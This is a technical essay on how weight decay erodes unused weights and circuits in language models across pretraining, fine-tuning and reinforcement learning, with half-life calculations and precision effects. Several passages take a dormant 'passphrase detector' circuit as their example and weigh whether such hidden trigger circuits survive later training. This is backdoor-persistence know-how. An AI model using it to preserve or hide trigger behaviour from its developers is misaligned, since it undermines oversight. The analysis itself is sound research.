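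A real run's λ can be far from the best value without raising the loss much. For a 111-million-weight model at 200 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues got a loss of 2.810 with default settings and 2.805 after tuning λ. A developer might reasonably ignore that difference, but doubling λ would double the number of half-lives. The law is therefore a better guide to the λ a careful developer would choose than to the number of half-lives in a given run. It also comes from AdamW runs on models that use all their weights on every token, so it may not hold for Muon or for mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of them.

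### Learning rates that fall to zero

The linear schedule in *Power Lines* comes from an earlier study by the same team, *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). For years, most developers had lowered the learning rate along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. *Straight to Zero* compared schedules on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using the best peak learning rate for each schedule. At 20 tokens per parameter, a linear decay to zero gave the lowest loss, and its advantage over stopping at a tenth of the peak grew with more data.

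Lowering only the final learning rate to zero has little effect on the number of half-lives. The average learning rate drops from 0.55 to 0.5 times the peak, which reduces the summed decay by 9%, so OLMoE would have had about 35 half-lives instead of 38. The difference is larger for a weight that loses its supporting gradient late. Under a linear fall to zero, the last tenth of a run contains only 1% of the summed decay. In OLMoE, a weight that fell out of use at the start of that tenth would have kept about 78% of its size instead of 60%.

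A developer could also use the better schedule to shorten training. A 610-million-weight model trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate falling to zero, reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the learning rate falling to a tenth of its peak. The shorter run used 60% less computation. With the same batch size, peak learning rate and λ, its summed decay would be 36% of the longer run's. If the longer run lasted ten half-lives, the shorter one would last 3.6, and the surviving fraction of an unused weight would be about 8% instead of 0.1%.

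Bergsma and colleagues explain the schedule's success with the same product of shrinkage factors that determines how long an unused weight survives. Early in training, a high learning rate moves the model away from its random starting weights. Later, gradient noise is the main obstacle, and a low learning rate reduces it by averaging over more updates. Good schedules therefore concentrate weight decay early in the run, which efficiently removes what remains of the starting weights.

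Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end, partly because this lets them extend the run without planning its length in advance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used such a schedule, with an average learning rate of 0.78 times the peak. For the same peak rate, λ and number of steps, this schedule produces about 40% more summed decay than a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak.

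### Heavier decay for easier fine-tuning

Developers could also shorten half-lives by raising λ, which may improve a model's reasoning after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. For reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 (ten times the default) at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 at 140.

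In the longer run, heavier weight decay produced a slightly worse pretrained model. The OLMo 2 model with 140 tokens per parameter had a pretraining loss of 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, however, both models with heavier decay did better on the reasoning tasks, so choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have been a mistake for those tasks.

These changes would have a large effect on unused weights. At λ = 0.3, the run with 140 tokens per parameter contains about 16 half-lives instead of 5. At 20 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the OLMo 2 model's half-lives from 0.45 to 4.5 and reduces the surviving fraction from 73% to 4%. If Meta had trained Llama 3 405B with λ = 0.3, a weight unused from the start would have shrunk to less than a millionth of its size, and one that fell out of use at the midpoint would have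 kept 6% instead of 40%. Even then, a weight that fell out of use at the start of the last tenth of training would have kept 95%.

It is unclear whether developers of the largest models will adopt heavier decay. Han and colleagues tested only fairly small models and only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not extend to reinforcement learning. They also suggest that for very large models trained for many steps, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning. In their experiments, the best λ fell as training lengthened, and it may keep falling beyond 140 tokens per parameter.

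Their measurements of attention matrices, which determine how a model combines information from different tokens, also show why the number of half-lives alone can't predict how much of a network will disappear. They estimated each matrix's rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it has an appreciable effect. Raising λ to 1.0 about halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. At the default λ of 0.1, the matrices stayed close to full rank, even in the released OLMo 2 1B, which trained for much longer. If many directions in those matrices had received no gradient, the long run should have erased them. Training apparently kept replenishing most of them, whether or not they were of much use.

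## Counting half-lives in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Unused weights hardly decay after pretraining, because developers then use much lower learning rates, fewer steps and often a smaller λ, and these reductions multiply. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the settings for a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that was pretrained and then trained on math problems with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, with a learning rate of 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, each step removed 0.004% of an unused weight. In reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.000001%. One pretraining step therefore removes about the same amount as 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

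### Published settings

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took OLMo 2 1B from the end of its main pretraining stage through the rest of its training, and the amount of decay fell sharply from stage to stage. The first of these stages was mid-training, a shorter stage in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on a different mix of data. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.000074 to zero over 23,842 steps, and λ was 0.1 for everything except the embeddings. The summed decay was 0.089, so an unused weight would have lost 8.5% of its size.

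The next two stages were supervised fine-tuning, at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and direct preference optimization (DPO), at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages used λ = 0, so no weights decayed. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. This stage used λ = 0.01, but its learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

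The runs in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) were short and used λ = 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning on math problems took 351 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so weight decay would remove at most 0.007% of an unused weight. Reinforcement learning on programming problems took 200 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so it would remove 0.001%.

The following table applies the half-life formula to these settings, assuming the learning rate stays at its peak. It also includes a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 10⁻⁶, with a λ of 0.1, which is common in pretraining.

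| Stage | η | λ | Half-life (steps) | Removed in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, *RL Excursions* settings | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1.7 million | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, math problems | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 3.5 million | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | None | 0 |
| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | None | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, pretraining λ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 6.9 million | 0.1% |
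| Reinforcement learning, programming problems | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 14 million | 0.05% |
| Reinforcement learning, *RL Excursions* settings | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 69 million | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 139 million | 0.005% |

Supervised fine-tuning could erase unused weights if developers made it long enough and kept the pretraining λ. *WildTrace* (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. With λ = 0.1, an unused weight would have a half-life of about 87,000 steps at that rate, comparable to the one in Llama 3 405B's pretraining. But few fine-tuning runs last nearly that long. The supervised schedule in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* is unusually long, with cycles of 50,000 steps, but because λ was 0.01, a full cycle would shrink an unused weight by at most 2%.

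### What one half-life would take

For reinforcement learning at η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, one half-life takes 6.9 million steps. Published runs are at least several hundred times shorter. One comparison in *Olmo 3* (2025) used 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-weight model. ProRL, an Nvidia project to test unusually long training, ran for more than 3,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, took more than 8,000 steps, or about 0.12% of a half-life at these settings.

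A "step" in a reinforcement learning paper can contain several optimizer updates, because developers often split the model's answers into smaller batches and update the weights on each one. In *WildTrace*, for example, 450 steps with four batches each make 1,800 updates. The half-life formula is in units of optimizer updates. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had also used four updates per step, it would have made about 32,000 updates, and weight decay would have removed 0.3% of an unused weight at η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1.

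More computing power would not necessarily close the gap. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). To fit 6.9 million updates into that run, each could take at most 52 GPU-seconds, or less than a second on 64 processors, including the time to generate and score the answers. Developers can also use extra computing power for larger batches or longer answers, which add no decay.

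A higher learning rate would shorten the half-life, but reinforcement learning becomes unstable at rates far below the one needed. Fitting one half-life into 10,000 updates at λ = 0.1 would require a learning rate of about 0.0007, which is higher than the peak rate of any pretraining run compared earlier. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that their runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 140 times lower. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

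The remaining option is to raise λ. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one half-life in 10,000 updates requires λ = 69. Because AdamW can rarely keep a weight above 1/λ, even the most useful weights would shrink toward 0.014 or less. The median weight in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured was between 0.010 and 0.018, so decay this strong would damage much of the model along with its unused parts.

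### When rounding cancels decay

The half-life formula treats weights as exact numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. If the decay in one step is too small, rounding returns the weight to its old value. The next step starts from that same value, so the decay never accumulates.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects an interval between two neighboring powers of two, and the fraction gives a position within it. In bfloat16, the fraction has 7 bits, which divide each interval into 128 equal parts. Between 1 and 2, the available numbers are 1/128, or 0.0078, apart. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest available number, so a change of less than half that gap, or 0.0039, has no effect.

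Half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is 0.39% of a weight just above 1 and 0.195% of a weight just below 2. The same range applies between any two consecutive powers of two, since the gaps grow in proportion to those powers. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this range for bfloat16. ηλ must therefore be at least about 0.002 for decay to change a weight stored in bfloat16.

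Even in pretraining, OLMoE-1B-7B had a peak ηλ of 0.00004, about a fiftieth of what weight decay needs to change a weight stored in bfloat16. Its unused embedding rows still shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts, so the optimizer must have worked with more precise numbers. Developers usually keep master weights, a higher-precision copy that the optimizer updates. The model computes with a bfloat16 copy, which the training software refreshes from the master weights after each update.

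Master weights normally use 32 bits, of which 23 hold the fraction. Half the gap between adjacent values is between 2⁻²⁵ and 2⁻²⁴ of the weight's size, or between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is precise enough for pretraining, but in many reinforcement learning recipes the decay per step falls below this threshold. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, ηλ is 10⁻⁸, a third of the smallest relative change that can register.

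PyTorch's standard AdamW code applies the decay before the gradient update, multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the multiplier should be 0.99999999. The nearest 32-bit numbers are 1 and about 0.99999994, so it rounds to exactly 1 and no weight decays. The multiplier drops below 1 only when ηλ exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁸, which requires a λ above 0.03 at this learning rate or a learning rate above 3 × 10⁻⁶ at this λ.

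The half-lives of 69 million and 139 million steps in the table are therefore only theoretical. With ordinary 32-bit master weights, a λ of 0.01 in those two recipes has the same effect on an unused weight as a λ of 0.

Just above the threshold, rounding changes the speed of decay without stopping it. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, the multiplier rounds to about 0.99999988 instead of 0.9999999, and PyTorch then rounds each product. With both roundings, the half-life is about 6.3 million steps instead of 6.9 million. With η = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the half-life is about 8.4 million steps instead of 14 million. Rounding speeds up decay in both cases, but the difference is far too small to matter in a run of a few thousand steps.

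### From master weights to the working model

Decay can shrink the master weights without changing the bfloat16 copy that computes the model's answers. Suppose a developer starts reinforcement learning from a model saved in bfloat16. Each master weight then starts exactly at a bfloat16 value and has to shrink by at least 0.195%, and for some weights by almost 0.39%, before the copy rounds to a different number. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, this takes roughly 20,000 to 39,000 updates. After 10,000 updates, an unused master weight would be 0.1% smaller, but its bfloat16 copy would be unchanged.

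Gradient updates cross the same threshold much sooner than decay does. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 consecutive updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 copy changes. If λ is 0.1, decay moves this weight a thousandth as far per step as a full-size gradient update, so decay alone would need about 13,000 steps. A small but consistent gradient can therefore easily outweigh decay in reinforcement learning.

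Some developers save memory by training without 32-bit master weights. Stochastic rounding can then preserve small changes that rounding to the nearest available number can lose. It chooses randomly between the two neighboring numbers, with the closer one more likely. If decay should shrink a weight by a tenth of the gap between those numbers, the weight moves by the whole gap one time in ten and otherwise stays put, so on average it shrinks by the right amount.

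For a bfloat16 weight of 1.5 with ηλ = 10⁻⁷, each step should remove 0.00000015, while the gap to the next lower value is 0.0078. Stochastic rounding would leave the weight unchanged for about 52,000 steps on average and then lower it by one gap. Halving a weight from 2 to 1 takes 128 such drops, so the average half-life remains close to 6.9 million steps, though individual weights typically vary from it by about 9%. In a run of 10,000 steps, most unused weights would not change at all, and a few would drop by almost 1%. Miahi and Belilovsky mention that some training software uses stochastic rounding for 8-bit formats, whose gaps are much wider.

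### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged

Most weights in a language model can look exactly the same after reinforcement learning as before it. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this stage, counting preference tuning as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

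They then retrained two models, passing gradients only to the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original. In one run they tracked throughout, 20% of the weights ended at new values, another 8% received updates that canceled out, and 72% never changed. They concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively inert.

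If those weights received no gradients, most of the model would be unused during reinforcement learning, and weight decay could in principle erase it. Later measurements make this unlikely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the unchanged weights to bfloat16. When they repeated the training in 32-bit arithmetic, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

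Miahi and Belilovsky found that in GRPO training on math problems, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the weights stayed the same in bfloat16. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the 32-bit master weights of a 30-billion-weight model with their bfloat16 copies under five reinforcement learning setups. At each step, more than 99.4% of the master weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights did. In one of these runs, 2.4% of the weights changed at each step in a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between representable values, and less than 0.1% changed in an 8-bit format.

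These are changes in a single step, but small updates to the master weights add up over a run. Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after whole runs, counting two bfloat16 weights as equal only if they were identical. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored any difference of 0.00001 or less, which in bfloat16 hides some real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. With the stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged. The figures for the two ProRL models, which were trained for more than 3,000 steps, were 36% and 38%.

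Zhu and colleagues agree that limited precision makes the updates look sparse, and found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Across five runs with different data and methods, the sets of changed weights in one layer overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates toward some weights and away from others. Some of the overlap may come from rounding, since smaller updates are enough to change smaller weights and all five runs started with the same weights.

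The unchanged weights confirm that weight decay does very little in this stage. If decay had removed more than 0.4% of every weight over a run, nearly all the weights that gradients did not hold in place would have changed, even in bfloat16. Since 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same, ηλ was probably below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step on average. Typical settings are well below that limit, so the measurement can't distinguish weak decay from none. Miahi and Belilovsky set λ to zero in their sparsity experiments, and most weights also looked the same from one step to the next.

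Decay also doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning changes so many more weights than reinforcement learning does. Over the 351-step run on math problems, decay would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.007%, far too little to change its bfloat16 value. Gradients must account for almost all of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the data. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, about 90% of its weights stayed the same, much as in reinforcement learning. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

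The gradient measurements also limit how many weights can be strictly unused. If about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, at most about 1% can have a gradient of exactly zero throughout the run. These could include the embeddings of absent tokens and the weights of units that never activate. Most of the weights that looked untouched in bfloat16 did receive gradients, though these may have been noise rather than supporting gradients.

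## Weights that receive weak, noisy or rare gradients

The half-life formula assumes a gradient of exactly zero, which is rare outside the input embeddings of absent tokens. In one experiment in *A Deafening Silence*, small models were trained further on 40 million tokens of Korean text. In the five models with separate input and output tables, v (Adam's running average of squared gradients) was then exactly zero for 35% to 51% of the input weights, which means they had received no gradient, but it was not zero for any of the output weights.

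The weights of a unit that never activates receive zero gradient only if the unit outputs exactly zero below its threshold. Many recent language models instead use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. For an input of −10, SiLU outputs about −0.0005. A passphrase detector built from such units would still receive tiny gradients on ordinary text. Weights that receive some gradient may or may not survive, depending on how consistent and frequent that gradient is.

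### Weak but consistent gradients

Weight decay shrinks a weight by ηλ|w| at each step. The gradient update is η times the normalized update, m/√v. To keep the weight from shrinking, the normalized update must average λ|w| in the direction away from zero. The learning rate cancels, so this condition is the same throughout the schedule. For λ = 0.1 and |w| = 0.02, the required average is 0.002, or 1/500 of a full-size step.

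A perfectly consistent gradient can meet this condition even if it is extremely small, because Adam divides out its size. The only limit is the constant δ in the denominator. For a constant gradient g, the normalized update is g/(g + δ), which at the default δ equals 0.002 when g is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. δ hardly matters in most of the network. In the models that *A Deafening Silence* examined, the median √v outside the embedding tables was between 550 and 4,200 times the default δ.

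Real gradients fluctuate from batch to batch. *MoLS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the average normalized update as |μ|/√(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean gradient and σ its standard deviation. The approximation ignores δ and assumes that μ and σ change slowly. When σ is much larger than |μ|, the expression is close to |μ|/σ, so a weight of 0.02 survives if its mean gradient is just 0.2% of σ.

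Larger batches help protect weights with weak gradients from decay, because they raise the ratio of the mean gradient μ to its noise σ. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) analyzes the gradient on a token's output weights once the model predicts that token well. The mean is then small, and the rest is mostly sampling noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch therefore doubles μ/σ. Larger batches also reduce the number of steps at which decay acts.

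Support also differs between parts of a model. Wen and colleagues measured μ/σ early in the pretraining of models with 60 million to 7 billion weights. It was typically 8 to 13 times lower in the input embeddings, and 4 to 10 times lower in the output table, than in the attention matrices that carry information between tokens. These are averages over large groups of weights, and individual weights may differ. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) finds that noise varied strongly from weight to weight in two language models, more than in an image classifier, although the models were trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. A mean gradient that keeps one weight from decaying may therefore be too weak to preserve a neighboring weight with noisier gradients.

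A weight with too little support at its current size doesn't necessarily vanish. Usually the supporting gradient grows as decay pulls the weight further from the value w* that the training data favor. Suppose the average normalized update is k(w* − w), where k measures how strongly the data resist a change. It balances decay when

w = w* × k/(k + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the weight stops shrinking at 90% of w* when k is 0.9 and at half of w* when k is 0.1.

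A consistent gradient may also push a weight away from its old value. During training on Korean, every prediction slightly lowered the probability of tokens that the new text never used. The resulting gradients on those tokens' output weights were tiny but nearly always had the same sign, so Adam turned them into nearly full-size steps. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models. Switching off weight decay made essentially no difference to forgetting in one model, and in another the difference was within random variation.

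In pretraining, such gradients seem to preserve output weights instead. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 usable tokens with near-zero input embeddings, and 92% of them still had output embeddings at least 0.3 times the median length.

### Gradients that are mostly noise

If a weight's gradients average exactly zero, they can't support it, but they keep moving it at random. Let r be the typical size of a single gradient divided by √v, which is about 1. Through the running average m, each gradient affects several updates, and in total it moves the weight by about ηr. Each step therefore adds η²r² to the variance of the weight, while decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. The variance stops growing when the two are equal, at ηr²/(2λ), so the equilibrium spread is

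r√(η/(2λ))

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) derives this noise floor for whole weight vectors. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the floor is about 0.039 per weight, which is larger than many of the weights in a trained language model.

AdamW averages ten or so random gradients, which cancels most of them, so theory predicts a normalized update of about 0.23 when β₁ = 0.9. *StoSignSGD* (2026) measured about 0.2 while fine-tuning GPT-2. Using 0.2 as r in this formula would understate the spread about fivefold, because successive updates share most of their gradients and push the weight in similar directions, which makes up for their smaller size.

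The noise doesn't slow the loss of the old value. After t steps at a constant learning rate, the weight is

w₀e^(−ηλt) + accumulated noise

Suppose a weight starts at 0.1. After one half-life, 0.05 of the old value remains, and the noise has a spread of 0.034. After three half-lives, 0.0125 remains and the spread is 0.038. The weight's typical size has fallen only to about 0.04 and will stay there, although only an eighth of its original value is left. This is the moving average that Wang and Aitchison describe, with new entries that carry no information about the old ones.

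Noise can hide the remnant in a single weight more easily than in a large group. Summing a thousand such weights after three half-lives, each multiplied by its original sign, gives 12.5 from the old pattern and only about 1.2 from the noise, if the noise is independent between weights.

The noise floor falls with the learning rate, but the weights may shrink too slowly to follow it. Kosson and colleagues observed this in an image classifier near the end of a cosine schedule. In the 100,000-step example with a linear schedule to zero, the accumulated noise would end at a spread of about 0.026 instead of zero. A weight that started at 0.1 would keep 0.022 of its old value.

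These results depend on the simplifying assumption that noise dominates the gradient. But Kosson and colleagues found that their model gave good predictions of how fast normalized weight vectors turn in a ResNet-50 image classifier and a modified GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

### Gradients that come rarely

A function may matter to the training loss only on unusual inputs. Its weights decay between those inputs, and a gradient partly restores them each time such an input appears.

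Suppose a weight normally receives no gradient, so both of Adam's averages are at zero, and then gets a single gradient g. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes 0.22g. The weight moves by 0.45η. This is the limit that Kingma and Ba give for the most extreme case of sparse gradients, (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate. But the weight keeps moving afterward, because m shrinks by 10% at each step and √v by only 2.5%. Each update is about 0.923 times the one before, so the total is

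0.447η / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 5.8η

One gradient therefore moves the weight almost as far as six full-size steps. With Adam's default β₂ of 0.999, the total is about 32η.

Over N steps, decay removes about ηλ|w|N. Setting this equal to 5.8η gives N = 5.8/(λ|w|), so the learning rate cancels again. For λ = 0.1 and |w| = 0.02, a gradient that always has the same sign needs to arrive only once every 2,900 steps or so to offset decay, which is about 420 of the 1.22 million batches in a run as long as OLMoE-1B-7B's. A weight of 0.2 would need a gradient once every 290 steps.

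This calculation ignores δ, which is reasonable only if g is well above 4 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient of a batch is an average over its tokens, so if only one token in a batch of 4.2 million uses the weight, averaging divides that token's gradient by 4.2 million. δ is then negligible only if the gradient before averaging is well above 0.2. Many rare gradients are probably smaller, in which case δ shrinks the weight's steps.

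Background noise weakens the result further. If other inputs give the weight random gradients of typical size σ, √v is about σ, and an extra gradient g moves the weight by about ηg/σ in total. When g equals σ, the total is η instead of 5.8η, and the gradient has to arrive every 500 steps to hold a weight of 0.02. When g is a tenth of σ, it has to arrive every 50 steps. This follows from the balance condition, since a gradient of size g that arrives once in N steps has a mean of g/N. Rare use therefore best preserves weights that receive no other gradients, such as the embeddings of rare tokens, and is less effective for weights in dense layers.

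OLMoE's embeddings are consistent with this but don't test the threshold. The tokens in Liu and colleagues' sample all kept embeddings of ordinary length, but none of them was likely to be rare enough. The whole run used about 14,000 times as many tokens as the sample, so a token that occurs once in the sample would appear about once every 87 steps, far more often than once in 2,900. One of the near-zero rows was almost 200,000 times as long as the others, possibly because its token appeared a few times and then never again.

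### Functions that share weights

The calculations above treat each weight separately, but one weight usually takes part in many functions. Neural networks can represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own unit, which is called superposition. A function that the network never uses on the training data may then consist largely of weights that other functions use all the time.

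In one example, a unit multiplies its inputs by a vector of weights w and adds up the results. Function A uses inputs along a direction a, and function B uses inputs along b. The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.3. At first the unit outputs 1 for both. The training data then contain only inputs for A.

Under plain gradient descent, every gradient points along a, so training can maintain only that part of w. Weight decay shrinks the rest, which lies at right angles to a, at the usual rate. If f is the fraction of that part that survives, the response to B is

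0.3 + 0.7f

The response to B falls to 0.65 after one half-life and eventually settles at 0.3, because decay removes only the part of the response that use of A does not support.

Shared use preserves part of the weights, but the function may depend on the part that disappears. For example, if the unit had originally responded to B with −1, its response would be 0.3 − 1.3f. It would reach zero after about two half-lives and then approach +0.3, which has the wrong sign.

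Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the updates that maintain A point somewhat away from a. If the rescaling stays steady, the response to B still approaches its limit at the rate ηλ, but the limit is no longer exactly 0.3.

A real layer serves many functions at once, and the training inputs may cover nearly every direction in its input space. If they do, decay alone can't erase an unused function, because the training data support every part of the weights. Gradients can still erase it, for example if its output interferes with functions used on the training data.

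Experiments on forgetting offer some indirect evidence that old and new abilities share weights. *A Deafening Silence* tested models that learned to follow Korean instructions while their feed-forward layers stayed frozen. Freezing reduced forgetting by 8% to 48%, but it also reduced new learning by 16% to 26%. With English instructions, a higher δ outside the embedding tables reduced forgetting in both models tested and impaired new learning in one. These results are consistent with shared weights, but freezing a whole layer would also reduce both forgetting and new learning if old and new abilities used different weights within it.

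### Telling the cases apart

A developer can often distinguish these cases by comparing two saved versions of a model. Treat the weights of interest as one vector, w₀ in the earlier version and w₁ in the later one, and let S be the summed decay between them. The retained fraction p is the part of w₁ that points along w₀:

p = (w₀ · w₁) / (w₀ · w₀)

| Gradient on the weights | Retained fraction p | Other changes in the weights |
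|---|---|---|
| None | e^(−S) | None |
| Noise only | About e^(−S) | Random changes, up to the noise floor |
| Supporting | Above e^(−S) | Usually some noise as well |
| Overwriting | Often below e^(−S), possibly negative | Changes in a consistent direction |

The comparison works best on large groups of weights, where the noise averages out, and when S is large enough to cause visible shrinkage. It is of little use in reinforcement learning, where e^(−S) is almost exactly 1.

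The optimizer's stored averages can also help show whether a weight has received gradients. A v of exactly zero is good evidence that it has had none, but a very small v may only mean that it has had none recently. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's contribution to v falls by 95% within 59 steps.

One can look for weak support directly by holding the model fixed and computing gradients on many batches, as Wen and colleagues did with 32 batches of 512 sequences. That was enough for averages over large parts of a model, but it can't show that a particular weight lacks support. A mean gradient of 0.002σ is enough to hold a weight at 0.02, but the random error in the estimated mean falls to that size only after 250,000 batches.

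Pooling the weights of a suspected circuit, by multiplying each weight's normalized gradient by the weight's sign and summing the results, greatly reduces the number of batches needed. For 10,000 weights with independent noise, about 100 batches would be enough to detect an average support of 0.002, which would be twice the random error. But 100 ordinary batches would probably miss a gradient that arrives once in 2,900 steps, so the sample must include inputs that use the circuit, weighted by how often they occur in training.

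## How smaller weights weaken a circuit's output

A circuit's output usually shrinks faster than its weights, because the signal passes through several weight matrices in turn and each one multiplies it. If every weight has halved, two matrices in a row produce a quarter of their original output, and three produce an eighth. This ignores normalization layers, which can cancel much of the effect.

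### The product rule

Suppose a circuit's output is a product of k weight matrices, none of which has a supporting gradient. After a summed decay of S, each matrix is e^(−S) times its original size, so the output is e^(−kS) times its original size. It halves every

0.693/(kηλ) steps

which is the half-life of the weights divided by k. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the weights halve every 23,100 steps, and the output of a circuit with k = 2 halves every 11,550.

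Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use the same rule in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In a network of κ layers without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Their network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the sign of any unit's input, so the same units stay active.

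Only matrices that decay count toward k. For example, if a passphrase detector reads token embeddings that training on ordinary text keeps at full size, only the detector's incoming and outgoing weights shrink, so k is 2. Adding more units side by side makes the output larger but doesn't change k.

Circuits that span several layers have a higher k. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the connection between two layers as the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. They also expand a simplified transformer into a sum of separate paths from input to output. Longer paths fade faster. If a circuit works partly through a path with k =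 2 and partly through one with k = 4, one half-life leaves a quarter of the first path's contribution and a sixteenth of the second's.

### Attention heads

An attention head copies information from some tokens to others. Its value and output matrices determine what it copies, and its query and key matrices determine which tokens it copies from. For a fixed choice of tokens, the copied signal is proportional to the product of the value and output matrices, so k = 2.

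The query and key matrices also form a product, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If both matrices halve, all the scores fall to a quarter, but the shares still add up to 1. The head therefore still copies information, with its attention spread more evenly across tokens. As the scores approach zero, what it copies approaches an equal mixture of all the tokens it can attend to.

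Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, ran Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head. The average gap was 5.7 and the largest was 14.8. If one token in the head with the largest gap had the highest score and all the others shared the lowest, that token would get 99.8% of the attention. After one half-life, with the query and key matrices both halved, the gap would be 3.7 and the token's share only 1%. If the value and output matrices had halved too, the signal from that token would be about 1/400 of its original strength.

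The token's share drops below one half when the gap falls below the logarithm of the number of competing tokens. In this example, this happens after 0.42 half-lives, or about 9,600 steps at the settings above. With 100 tokens, it would happen after 0.84 half-lives, so a decaying head fails on long texts first. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives the same logarithmic threshold for competitors with equal scores. It also shows that, in general, the threshold depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score.

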